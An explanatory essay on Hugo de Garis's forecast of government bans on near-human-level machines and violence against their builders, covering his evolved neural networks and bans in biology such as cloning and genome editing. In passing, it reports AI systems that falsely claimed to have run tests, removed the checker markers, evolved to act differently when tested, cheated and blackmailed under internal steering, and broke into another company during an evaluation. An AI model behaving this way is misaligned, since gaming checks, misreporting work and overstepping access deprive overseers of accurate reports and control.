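# Government opposition to evolving near-human-level machines, and the risk of violence against their builders

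## What did Hugo de Garis predict?

Hugo de Garis is an Australian-born computer scientist who built artificial neural networks by simulated evolution, working in Belgium, Japan, the United States and China. From 1989 on, he also wrote about where such work would lead. He predicted that as machines came close to human intelligence, frightened publics would press their governments to ban further advances. Some builders would refuse to stop, and the dispute would end in a war late in the twenty-first century that would kill billions of people. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book-length draft that predates the published book by four years, gives the fullest account of the steps leading to this war.

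De Garis forecasts four developments, each growing out of the one before. Governments would punish builders under the law. States would pressure or attack other states that let the building continue. Private opponents would sabotage companies and kill the people who run them. Finally, there would be general war. But these developments need not go together. For example, a country can outlaw a line of research without bloodshed, and a fanatic can murder a researcher whose own government is funding the research.

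The idea of a society that turns on its machines is much older than de Garis's prediction. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that destroyed its more recent machines centuries earlier, after a professor persuaded people that machines were evolving and would one day supplant them. The story also includes a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists", which the anti-machinists won. De Garis, by contrast, was writing about his own work and gave dates for his predictions.

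### A builder of evolved brains

Born in Sydney in 1947, de Garis took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, left Australia in his early twenties and worked for some years in the computer industry. At 40 he went back to university, in Brussels, for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. There, around 1989, he began to evolve neural networks. A neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass signals to one another through weighted connections, and the weights determine what the network does. De Garis's program generated the weights at random, gave each resulting network a score, called its fitness, on a task such as making simulated stick legs walk, and copied the best scorers with small random changes, round after round. This method, which he called evolutionary engineering, builds a system without anyone designing its inner workings.

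De Garis's doctoral networks had at most 16 neurons each. In 1993, at a laboratory in Kyoto, he announced that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, and colleagues laughed at him. By 2001 he had the CAM-Brain Machine, a special-purpose computer built by the engineer Michael Korkin. It could evolve one small network in a few seconds and hold up to 64,000 such networks, or about 75 million neurons. By then de Garis had moved to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels, and the title page of the 2001 draft already lists him at Utah State University. In 2008 he was at Xiamen University, directing the China-Brain Project. *The Artilect War*, a short conference paper from that year that reuses the draft's title, describes the project as a four-year, 3 million RMB effort to assemble a brain from 15,000 evolved modules.

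This record lends his political predictions some authority, but less than he hoped. De Garis argued that people should take his warning seriously because he worked as a brain builder. Yet he missed his own neuron target by more than a factor of ten, and he conceded in the draft that he still had no artificial brain to show. The networks his team was evolving performed tasks such as detecting whether a line moved up or down. He had no inside knowledge of near-human-level machines, meaning machines whose general intellectual performance approaches a person's, so he was an outsider like everyone else when he predicted what governments would do about them.

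### Artilects and the people who fight over them

"Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is de Garis's word for a machine far more intelligent than any human. He thought the gap would eventually reach a factor of trillions of trillions. He expected humanity to split into camps over whether to build artilects. Cosmists want them built and accept the risk that they may wipe out humanity. Terrans want to stop the building, in the extreme case by force. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their brains.

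De Garis expected the Terrans to treat Cyborgs and Cosmists as a single enemy. He thought it naive to hope that everyone could become a Cyborg and so have no superior species to fear. That would work only if all of humanity converted at the same pace, and those who held back would regard a heavily modified neighbour as an artilect in disguise.

Terrans argue that nobody can be certain how a vastly superior machine would treat people, especially if its makers had evolved it and did not understand how it worked, so the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build one. The Cosmist case is closer to religion. Cosmists see the artilect as the next step in evolution and a refusal to build it as a tragedy on a cosmic scale. De Garis admitted that he chose the two labels to flatter the Cosmists. He also admitted that he exaggerated the division for dramatic effect, since most people would be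 partly Terran and partly Cosmist.

In the draft's first chapter, de Garis wrote "So publicly I'm Terran" and then "Privately I'm Cosmist." He had avoided taking a side for about ten years, then chose one after friends accused him of hypocrisy. He meant his public warnings to give humanity the chance to stop people like himself. He saw no reason to stop yet, because he thought near-human intelligence was decades away. In a short essay of the same year, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) said of his allegiance "I'm both", and added that for the next 30 years or so brain-based computers would be far too useful to suppress.

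De Garis forecast a ban that he did not want to last and a war that he said kept him awake at night, so the forecast is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking. It is easier to suspect some salesmanship, since he wanted a Hollywood film on the theme and was a founder member of Artilect Productions, a small company that hoped to make one.

### The forecast of 2001, step by step

The story in chapter 6 of the draft begins with popular robots that clean, teach and keep people company. Every few years, people replace them with smarter ones, and in time the world economy comes to depend on this industry. Intellectuals debate artilects early on, run out of new arguments, and wait for the engineers to catch up. Then ordinary owners notice that the gap between their machines and themselves is closing, and start to ask how smart "they" will let these machines get.

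De Garis predicted that public unease would rise sharply as the machines neared human-level performance, and that governments would set up national advisory boards. He expected little from these boards, which would repeat what the early alarmists had said in milder, more political language. Around the same time, fringe violence would begin. Terran hate groups would sabotage brain-building companies, assassins would kill some company heads, and leading researchers would get bodyguards.

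In this version, the ban follows a machine accident rather than the killings. The killings make the public pay attention, but people go on grudgingly accepting cleverer machines as long as the machines hurt nobody. De Garis invoked Murphy's Law to argue that once machines are clever enough to do something seriously wrong, sooner or later one of them will. He declined to say what it would be but suggested possibilities, including a household robot that poisons its owners, soldier robots out of control, a stock-market shock that throws millions out of work, and a network of machines that blackmails its programmers. He doubted that the first such incident would happen in a home, because manufacturers would have too much to lose from a badly tested product. It might take a series of incidents before politicians acted.

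De Garis then predicted that the United Nations "will probably attempt to ban artilect building beyond a certain humanly safe ...". Such a rule is a capability ceiling, a legal limit on how intelligent a machine may be, as distinct from a duty to test it, report it or keep it secure. Elsewhere in the draft he called the limited quantity the "artificial intelligence quotient", but in describing the ban he gave no way to measure it.

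De Garis did not think states would quickly agree to a ban. He expected company heads and politicians responsible for employment to resist. If the triggering incident came before 2050, there would probably be no global government to settle the matter. His example was Japan, which he considered the leader in robotics. If Japan obeyed the ban while Korea or China ignored it, Japan would lose its lead and much of its standard of living, so it might well refuse from the start.

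If most advanced countries nonetheless adopt the ban, committed Cosmists will go underground or abroad. If one person can by then build an artilect in a basement, ordinary policing will not catch those in hiding, and de Garis expected democracies to become more like police states in trying to find them. He spoke of an "artilect-witch-hunt" in which universities and laboratories dismiss known Cosmists, the authorities spy on them at home, and the more fanatical Terrans murder a few. Emigrants can choose a poor country that enforces the ban laxly, where foreign intelligence services may still harass them, or a rich country that has rejected the ban. If enough of them choose rich countries, the Terran countries may impose an economic embargo on their hosts.

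De Garis predicted that research would continue in countries that had not yet adopted Terran policies, so incidents would continue too, and each one would strengthen the Terran faction at home and the anger abroad. Eventually, he concluded, "probably every country on the planet will adopt official Terran policies", which he called the most probable outcome.

De Garis gave very little argument for this last step, though much of his prediction depends on it. The incidents have to continue and be bad enough to outweigh the commercial and military advantages of carrying on. In chapter 4, where he set out the Cosmist case, he had described those advantages as close to irresistible. In that chapter, American and Chinese defence planners dare not fall behind each other. Governments protect their weapons laboratories even against a majority of their own citizens, respond to stronger opposition with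 more secrecy, and try a Terran for treason for attempting to sabotage the work. De Garis asked in a parenthesis whether the protection would last only "until the last minute?", which is about as near as he came to reconciling the two chapters. He called his belief that the Terrans would prevail in public opinion a gut feeling, although the audiences at his lectures split about evenly.

De Garis mentions prison and execution in chapter 5 of the draft, which presents the Terran case. Near the end of the chapter, he gives up calm argument, announces that he will aim for the reader's gut, and speaks as an angry Terran addressing Cosmists who have moved into space. In this role he says that the Terrans will watch every brain builder, and that those who exceed the "globally legislated artificial intelligence limits" will "go to jail for life or be executed". In the sequence of events in chapter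 6, builders lose their posts and their privacy, and fanatics kill some of them, but de Garis describes no court and no sentence for breaking the ban. Anyone who cites him as predicting that states will execute AI researchers is therefore relying on a speech he wrote for an imagined Terran.

### Where forecast turns into speculation

De Garis then asked what the Cosmists would do once every country had gone Terran. From this point on, he wrote, "I make no pretence that my opinions are anything but speculations". This disclaimer comes after his predictions of the ban, the witch-hunt, the embargo and the worldwide Terran victory, but before those of the hidden colony and the war.

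In the speculative part, rich and brilliant Cosmists form a secret society and leave the Earth. De Garis considered having them found a state on Earth but rejected the idea because Terran nations could destroy it in a first strike. He preferred an asteroid with a few hundred inhabitants, perhaps passing as miners or as a religious order. The colonists work on both artilects and weapons. When the Terrans discover the colony's purpose, each side threatens the other and a stand-off follows, much like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. The stand-off then breaks down. If the Terrans win, they suppress the research more brutally than before, a later generation of Cosmists tries again, and the cycle repeats until the Cosmists succeed.

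De Garis was more certain that there would be a major war than of how it would start. He said the details did not matter much, because two sides that hate each other enough to kill and have equally advanced weapons will probably fight a major war. Elsewhere in the draft he called such a war "almost certain". But he also considered eight less terrible outcomes, and he was less certain in his replies to them than that phrase suggests. He granted that people might simply get used to artilects, which would then leave the planet, and called this "definitely a plausible scenario". In another scenario, the Cosmists escape, build their artilects and see them leave for the stars. He said this might be the one that really happens, but then decided that the Terrans would catch the Cosmists first. He often rejected the peaceful outcomes on the grounds that responsible Terran leaders would not tolerate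 the risk, but he asserted this rather than arguing for it.

The dates are loose. De Garis wrote that the real timing would depend on how fast engineers could deliver intelligent machines, but he did give a rough calendar:

- Intellectuals begin a vigorous debate between 2000 and 2010.
- An artificial-brain industry is on its feet by 2010 and thriving by 2020.
- Molecular-scale robots arrive between 2020 and 2030 and let neuroscientists work out how brains function.
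- The first "interestingly" intelligent artilects come no earlier than 2030. He doubted that any would reach the human level within 50 years, that is, before about 2050.
- The war comes in the second half of the century, probably late in it.

De Garis's prediction about governments depends less on any of these years than on what his glossary calls "climbing time", the interval between the first signs of real intelligence in artilects and the moment when their intelligence rises rapidly beyond human control. If the climb takes less than about five years, he wrote, the debate will have no time to intensify and there will be no artilect war. There might still be a war between humans and artilects, which humans would have no chance of winning. He expected a climb of at least ten years, because he thought engineers would have to copy the brain piece by piece as neuroscientists deciphered it. The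 boards, incidents, United Nations negotiations and embargoes he predicted would all take time, and most of them would never happen during a fast climb.

### Three versions, three roles for governments

De Garis told this story several times over two decades, and he changed his mind about the role of governments. In the earlier version, they are more likely to fund building near-human-level machines than to outlaw it. Existing governments outlaw it only in the 2001 draft. In the later version, one of the camps takes the decisive step by seizing a government.

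De Garis first set out his prediction in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay dated May 1989 and published in a philosophy journal the next year (De Garis, 1990). He expected that whether to allow artilects would become a pressing question in 20 to 50 years, or between about 2009 and 2039. He thought it unlikely that a world state with the power to enforce a ban would exist by then. Military powers would argue that they could not risk stopping in case the other side built smarter soldier robots, and this pressure might keep the research funded "until it is too late". He imagined a ban only "for the purposes of discussion", mainly to ask whether it would be right to keep it forever. He thought the need to control artilects was a strong motive for creating a skeleton world government, and he insisted that getting one within a generation was less naive than it sounded.

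De Garis's 1989 account also had fewer factions, with no Cyborgs, and it called the opponents "Terras". He foresaw a bitter conflict on a "planetary and military scale", but named no assassins, police measures or penalties. He thought the conflict might be avoided by shipping the Cosmists to a distant planet and letting them live with the consequences, but he doubted whether politicians would accept this, since the artilects might come back. By 2001 he had made the same journey into space the setting in which the conflict breaks out, rather than a way to avoid it.

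The 2001 draft keeps the military rivalry of 1989 and adds a force strong enough to overcome it, public fear after a run of accidents. De Garis's short essay of February 2001 does not mention a ban, whether by law or treaty. It goes directly from the split between the camps to Terrans who try to exterminate Cosmists and Cosmists who arm themselves in defence. ETC Books published the book in 2005. The steps and wording above come from the 2001 draft, and the book may differ.

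By 2008 de Garis had dropped the ban from his summary. The conference paper mentioned an upper limit on machine intelligence only as one of the questions that worried people would ask. In this version, political parties form around the three camps and the debate grows heated, then violent. Company heads are assassinated and robot factories are set on fire. The scenario has no triggering accident, United Nations, holdout country or asteroid. The Terrans take power in a worldwide coup against the global government that he now thought likely to exist by the middle of the century, then begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. National defence departments remain a stronghold of Cosmism because China and the United States still cannot let each other get ahead.

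De Garis reasoned that the Terrans would have to stage their coup while their opponents were still human, because they would lose any fight once artilects and advanced Cyborgs existed. In his scenario, the Cosmists read the Terrans' arguments and anticipate the attack, so they arm in advance and hit back at once. In 2008 he had the Terrans capture a world government to launch a purge. In 1989 he had wanted a world government because he thought nothing else could have enforced a ban.

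## Why would building a machine by evolution alarm a government?

De Garis thought his own laboratory work would give the Terrans their best technical argument. Builders who evolve a machine do not design its insides and usually cannot explain them, so they cannot tell a government how it will behave. He called this the "unpredictable complexity" argument and expected the Cosmists to have great difficulty refuting it. Part of it has failed, because he believed builders would have to use evolution, and the leading AI models of 2026 got their abilities mainly by another method. But builders still cannot tell from a good score what they have made, and this applies to those models as much as to his networks.

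### Mutate, test, select

For his doctorate, de Garis evolved networks that moved stick legs. In the working figures he gave, each network had 16 neurons, and every neuron sent signals to all 16, itself included, for a total of 256 connections. He wrote the weight of each connection as 8 binary digits, so a whole network was a string of 2,048 zeros and ones. His program started with, say, 100 random strings and measured the fitness of each by the distance its legs walked in a fixed time. To vary the best strings, the program flipped an occasional digit, and sometimes cut two parent strings at the same place and swapped the ends. Most of these changes made the walking worse. Now and then a change improved it, and the descendants of that string gradually took over the population. After a few hundred rounds he had a network that walked quite well.

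This procedure never involves examining how a network works, a property de Garis called "complexity independence". The engineer can ignore the complexity of what is evolving, because survival depends only on the score, and so the result can be more complex than anything a person could design. De Garis (1991) had already argued that people could build an artificial nervous system this way even though its dynamics were probably too complicated to analyse. On a web page from February 2001, he claimed that his special hardware could evolve circuits "beyond the intellectual design limits of human electronic engineers". But some of his modules never evolved the behaviour he wanted, and he called evolutionary engineering a "black art" with no theory to guide it.

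A small example shows what the engineer gives up. Suppose a controller decides whether a robot arm moves, based on three yes/no inputs: whether someone has given the command, whether the power is steady, and whether a person is within reach. These inputs combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. The controller has to output "move" or "stay" for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible behaviours.

The builder tests five of the eight cases: the four with nobody within reach, and one with a person within reach but no command and unsteady power. A perfect score depends only on those five cases, so controllers with 2^3 = 8 different behaviours in the other three can all achieve it. One of these controllers keeps the arm still in all three untested cases, while another moves it in all three, each time with a person within reach. Selection does not favour either controller, because their scores are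 identical.

In general, n yes/no inputs give 2^n cases, and if the builder tests t of them, 2^(2^n − t) behaviours get a perfect score. With 10 inputs there are 1,024 cases. A builder who tests 1,000 of them, almost 98 percent, leaves 24 untested, so more than 16 million (2^24) behaviours get a perfect score. Testing one more case halves that number, but adding an input doubles the number of cases. The robot arm has only eight cases, so the builder can easily test them all. With 40 inputs there are over a trillion, and for a machine that listens to speech and watches a room, nobody could list them all.

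The formula counts possibilities but doesn't measure how likely each one is. Among the perfect scorers, the type of network and the order of the mutations make some behaviours much more likely than others. A builder needs some reason other than the score to believe that the likely behaviours are usually sensible, though they may be.

### The argument, and its missing alternative

De Garis scattered the argument over several pages of the 2001 draft. In order, it runs:

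1. A brain-like machine is too complex for people to design. The human brain has about a quadrillion connections, and engineers would not know how to wire so many.
2. Builders will therefore have to evolve it.
3. Nobody can predict an evolved machine's behaviour from its structure.
4. So nobody can estimate the risk that it will harm people.
5. Near the human level, the tests may themselves be dangerous, so builders should not run the experiment at all.

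The fifth step matters most to a government because a minister who accepts it has to forbid the experiment. The Cosmists' obvious answer to the fourth is to test the machines in the factory before selling them, so a minister who accepts only the first four steps can demand more testing.

The first premise has held up, but the second has not. Nobody writes the billions of weights of a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text) by hand. However, in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a review of the field, the computer scientist Yampolskiy observed that researchers do not evolve nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention. He considered several explanations and concluded that doing so requires too much computation.

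Companies train their leading models mainly by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that would. Evolution has to try a change to find out whether it helps, which is practical for a network with 256 weights but far too slow for one with billions.

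Evolution has since come back as a way of using models that gradient descent has already trained. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a population of programs that improves in a loop modelled on natural selection. A language model "mutates" some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, serves as the fitness function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only top-ranked programs that run correctly go back into the database, and that the ranking also preserves some variety, for instance in program length.

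De Garis's program flipped digits at random, whereas the changes in AlphaEvolve come from a network trained by gradient descent on a great deal of human code. The recent success of evolution therefore does not support his second premise.

Gradient descent, like evolution, selects by score. This answers what seems a serious objection, that a government need not worry much about the dangers of evolution if builders are approaching human-level performance by another route. In the first stage of training, the score measures how well the model predicts text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned high marks. Nobody specifies the inner workings in either stage. The formula 2^(2^n − t) also has no term for the search method, so there are eight perfect controllers whether a builder reaches one of them by mutation or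 by gradient descent.

The reply is right, but it changes the argument. The second premise must now be that builders have to find such a machine by searching for a high score, because they cannot design it. This premise describes current practice well, but it gives a government no special reason to fear evolution.

### What high scorers turn out to be

A famous experiment supports the third premise, that nobody can predict an evolved system from its structure. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described it in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He evolved a circuit on a patch of 10 by 10 cells in a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz without the clock that engineers would normally use to keep time. Thompson began with 50 random designs of 1,800 bits each and tested every design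 on the real chip. After a few thousand generations, the circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at a fixed value, one after another, to find which ones mattered. Most of the 100 cells were idle. But holding some of the others made the circuit perform worse, even though no wire led from them to the output. The circuit was apparently using physical properties of the silicon that a wiring diagram doesn't show. When he loaded the same design onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. It worked over the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved, and he had no reason to expect it to work outside that range.

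Thompson's circuit illustrates de Garis's point very well, but the example has limits. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit in detail and explained much of it. This fits de Garis's own view that engineers could analyse a single module with enough tedious work but would learn little from it about how to design the next one. A software network also has no stray electrical effects to exploit, and its builder can read all its weights and signals, even without knowing what they mean.

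Evolution produces a simple trick that satisfies the score more often than it produces a baffling mechanism. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand reports of such tricks. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, wanted simulated creatures that walked, so he scored them on speed over the ground. He got tall, stiff bodies that fell over. De Garis scored his stick legs in a similar way, so the same thing could have happened to him. In another case, researchers evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program, and their test checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning "repair" returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

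Researchers volunteered these anecdotes because they were striking, so they don't show how often such tricks occur. The researchers had also noticed the tricks, usually by looking at what the winner did. But the anecdotes do show that the robot-arm problem arises in practice, and that a winner can fail on untested cases that matter to the builder.

The same thing has happened in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding assistant that is built on a modern language model and rewrites its own program. The language model stays fixed while the surrounding code evolves. The system produces altered versions of itself, tests them on programming tasks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its success rate on a benchmark of real software repairs rose from 20 to 50 percent.

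Some versions falsely reported that they had run tests. The researchers tried to evolve this fault away by having the program insert a marker wherever a tool had really run, and scoring each version with a checker that relied on the markers. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to detect. The researchers found this out because the archive recorded every change, which is an advantage of evolving readable code rather than weights.

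Readable code is the best counterexample to the third premise, because it shows that selection by score can produce incomprehensible products but does not always do so. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that their system had produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Google chose the rule partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

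*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check so far of what such systems produce. It covers 121 runs of four systems, OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, with five language models writing the changes. Each run lasted 100 rounds. In a typical run, the mathematical programs grew by about a third, while the competition programs hardly grew. About 30 percent of the lines of code added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the program's ancestry.

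Much of the progress was also fairly ordinary. The researchers took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this tuning matched or beat the best score evolution had reached by the end. None of this resembles de Garis's picture of structures that outgrow human understanding, though one would not expect to see such structures after 100 rounds on small problems.

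One of their experiments does support him. For each of 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, they gave a language model the same instructions ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran and were almost never the same as the original, yet they typically reached about three quarters of its score. Quite different programs can do similarly well, so a builder who knows that a program scores well still knows little about which program it is.

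### From unpredictable to too dangerous to test

De Garis moved too quickly from the third premise to the fourth, because people often estimate risks without understanding the mechanism. For example, doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and learned from experience how often patients came to harm.

A similar calculation applies to machines. If a machine completes N independent trials without doing harm, its rate of harm is, with 95 percent confidence, below roughly 3/N. A thousand harmless trials therefore give an upper limit of about 0.3 percent per use. If a million households each used the machine once a day, that limit would still allow about 3,000 harmful acts daily.

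The calculation depends partly on the trials resembling the machine's later use. Pelleriti and colleagues found that they quite often don't. In the programming competitions, the evolving systems worked towards a public score, while the organisers judged entries on private test cases. When the researchers rescored the successive winners on the private cases, two of the four systems had overfitted (improved on the public cases at the expense of the private ones) on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem. Writing a good score is hard even for specialists. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it to valid solutions.

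The second condition is that the machine behaves the same way in a test as outside it. The Lehman collection contains a counterexample from Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After he randomised the inputs, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Selection produced this behaviour in tiny programs with nothing one could call a plan, because it favoured whatever passed the test and then copied fast.

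These cases support a weaker version of the fourth premise. Builders can estimate the risk of a machine they do not understand, but the estimate may be badly wrong if it comes from the same tests used to select the machine. Keeping some tests out of the selection process helps. Pelleriti and colleagues used private cases in this way to expose the overfitting.

An unknown risk is also not necessarily a high one. De Garis's Terrans find an unknown risk intolerable because they think the survival of the species is at stake, and so they insist on zero risk. Governments do not hold reactors or medicines to that standard. They might apply it to a machine that could kill everyone, but their reason would then be the size of the possible loss, and that reason would apply equally to a machine designed by hand.

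De Garis based the fifth premise on the possibility that a machine under test would "explode into hyper intelligence" and escape control. In the next chapter of the draft, he doubted that this would happen within about 50 years, but he admitted that he might be wrong and that the Terrans would exploit the doubt. A more ordinary danger is that a system with tools and network access can do damage during a test without any leap in intelligence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

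This is good reason to isolate a machine before testing it, but it justifies banning the test only if nobody can isolate the machine well enough. A ban would also create a problem for the Terrans, who want to stop machines at a safe level of intelligence, because a government cannot find that level without testing machines near it.

### Can builders look inside?

If builders could tell from a network's weights how it would behave, the third premise would be false and most of the argument would fail. Interpretability researchers are trying to do this. They look for patterns of activity in a network that correspond to recognisable ideas, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. Their methods don't depend on how the network was produced, so they also apply to evolved networks.

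They have had partial success. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models reached particular answers. In one case the model added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers could tell from their inspection that this explanation was wrong. But they said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the mechanism.

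More recent work comes closer to what a regulator would want to know, because it connects a model's internal state to cheating. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) finding patterns in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model more likely to cheat on programming tests that it could not pass honestly, and more likely to resort to blackmail in a staged scenario. The researchers could also make the cheating less likely.

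De Garis claimed that such structures would be too complex to predict even in principle. Results of this kind are evidence against this claim, but they do not yet let a government dismiss his worry, because finding a pattern behind one kind of misconduct is much easier than showing that no other pattern will cause harm in an untried situation. In the robot-arm example, an inspector would have to work out the answers in the three untested cases from the machine's internal structure. Interpretability can now do this for some behaviours of some models, but it cannot certify a whole machine, and de Garis expected machines to keep growing more complex while people tried to understand them.

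### Could a law single out evolution?

A government alarmed by this might try to ban the method, but it would first have to define it. A definition such as "vary, test and keep the best" would also cover much ordinary engineering. For example, a company might train five versions of a model, test them and develop the best one further.

Some training methods mix evolution with gradient descent, so a court would struggle to classify them. In population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, a group of networks learns by gradient descent while the program periodically replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Other methods estimate a gradient by trying random changes to the weights.

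A broad definition would cover harmless work, such as packing circles into a square or scheduling jobs in a data centre, and a narrow one would miss the most capable models, which companies train mainly by gradient descent. Builders could also switch methods easily. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and others showing that simple baselines can match elaborate evolutionary systems. The software is also already public. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free, open evolutionary system that performs well even with language models anyone can download.

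A more workable rule would cover systems that rewrite themselves and select their own successors without a person approving each step. The Darwin Gödel Machine might fall under such a rule, but a program that packs circles would not. Some proposed treaties do limit research methods. But this rule would also apply to a system that retrained itself by gradient descent, so it would target unsupervised self-modification rather than evolution.

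The United Nations ban in de Garis's 2001 forecast limits how intelligent a machine may be, regardless of how it is built. De Garis did not propose to outlaw evolutionary engineering. He used evolution to explain why people would be frightened enough to want the limit.

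## When have governments stopped research before it reached its goal?

De Garis forecast a ban that would stop builders because of what their work might later produce. Governments have imposed such limits several times, mostly in biology, but nearly all were narrower than the ban he predicted. Some forbade only the last step, such as placing a cloned embryo in a womb. Others withdrew public money but left privately funded laboratories alone. Scientists went to prison in only one of the five cases below.

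### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and let bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up a toxin gene or part of a cancer-causing virus, escape from the laboratory and spread among people. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Nobody had been hurt, and the letter had no legal force, but researchers generally complied.

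This pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. These precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The participants ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines that laboratories had to follow or risk losing their grants.

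Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the work, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports that in July 1976, after two packed hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments. The council later extended the moratorium by three months while a citizens' board studied the danger.

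The board recommended letting the research continue under extra safeguards. In February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead but lost, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. He then voted for the board's version, which made the decision unanimous. Companies came to Cambridge, partly because it now had settled rules. The Harvard Crimson credits this stability with making banks willing to invest there. The NIH gradually relaxed its own guidelines from 1978 as the feared accidents did not happen. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. It would have fewer rules for low-risk work and cover all biological hazards.

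Vellucci's fear was very close to the one de Garis gave his Terrans. Frightened residents did push their government to halt the research, but only for half a year. Researchers could begin with crippled bacteria, see that nothing went wrong and move on to riskier experiments, so each harmless result weakened the case for stopping.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell. They had needed 277 reconstructed eggs to get one lamb. Trying the same with people was likely to cause miscarriages and badly damaged babies, and many people also objected to making a child as a copy of someone else. Religious leaders, politicians and most scientists wanted a limit. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning a human being.

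Britain made human reproductive cloning a crime with the Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001. Anyone who placed in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation faced up to ten years in prison. Parliament passed the act in a hurry because a judge had just ruled that the existing law, which defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, did not cover cloned ones. A ban on evolved machines would leave a similar gap, because it would not cover other methods that produce the same result.

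Many other countries banned human cloning, and a Council of Europe treaty of 1998 binds the states that ratified it. A worldwide treaty failed because some governments would accept only a ban that also covered cloning embryos for research. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The US Congress split over the same question and never passed a federal ban.

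Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, although a Chinese team announced in 2018 the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. Human cloning is the best precedent for de Garis's claim. Dozens of countries banned it before anyone had achieved it, without a prior accident or a world government, and the bans have held for more than twenty years.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier after 2012. Scientists worried that unintended damage would pass to later generations, and some feared a new eugenics. In 2015 a UNESCO panel called for a halt (Genetic Literacy Project, *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing*, 2015). That year a group of scientists published a letter urging caution, and Paul Berg was one of its first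 two signatories, according to Gizmodo.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 prohibited this but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also found that he and his collaborators had forged ethical review documents. Two collaborators received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. China then made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a specific crime, punishable since March 2021 by up to seven years in prison.

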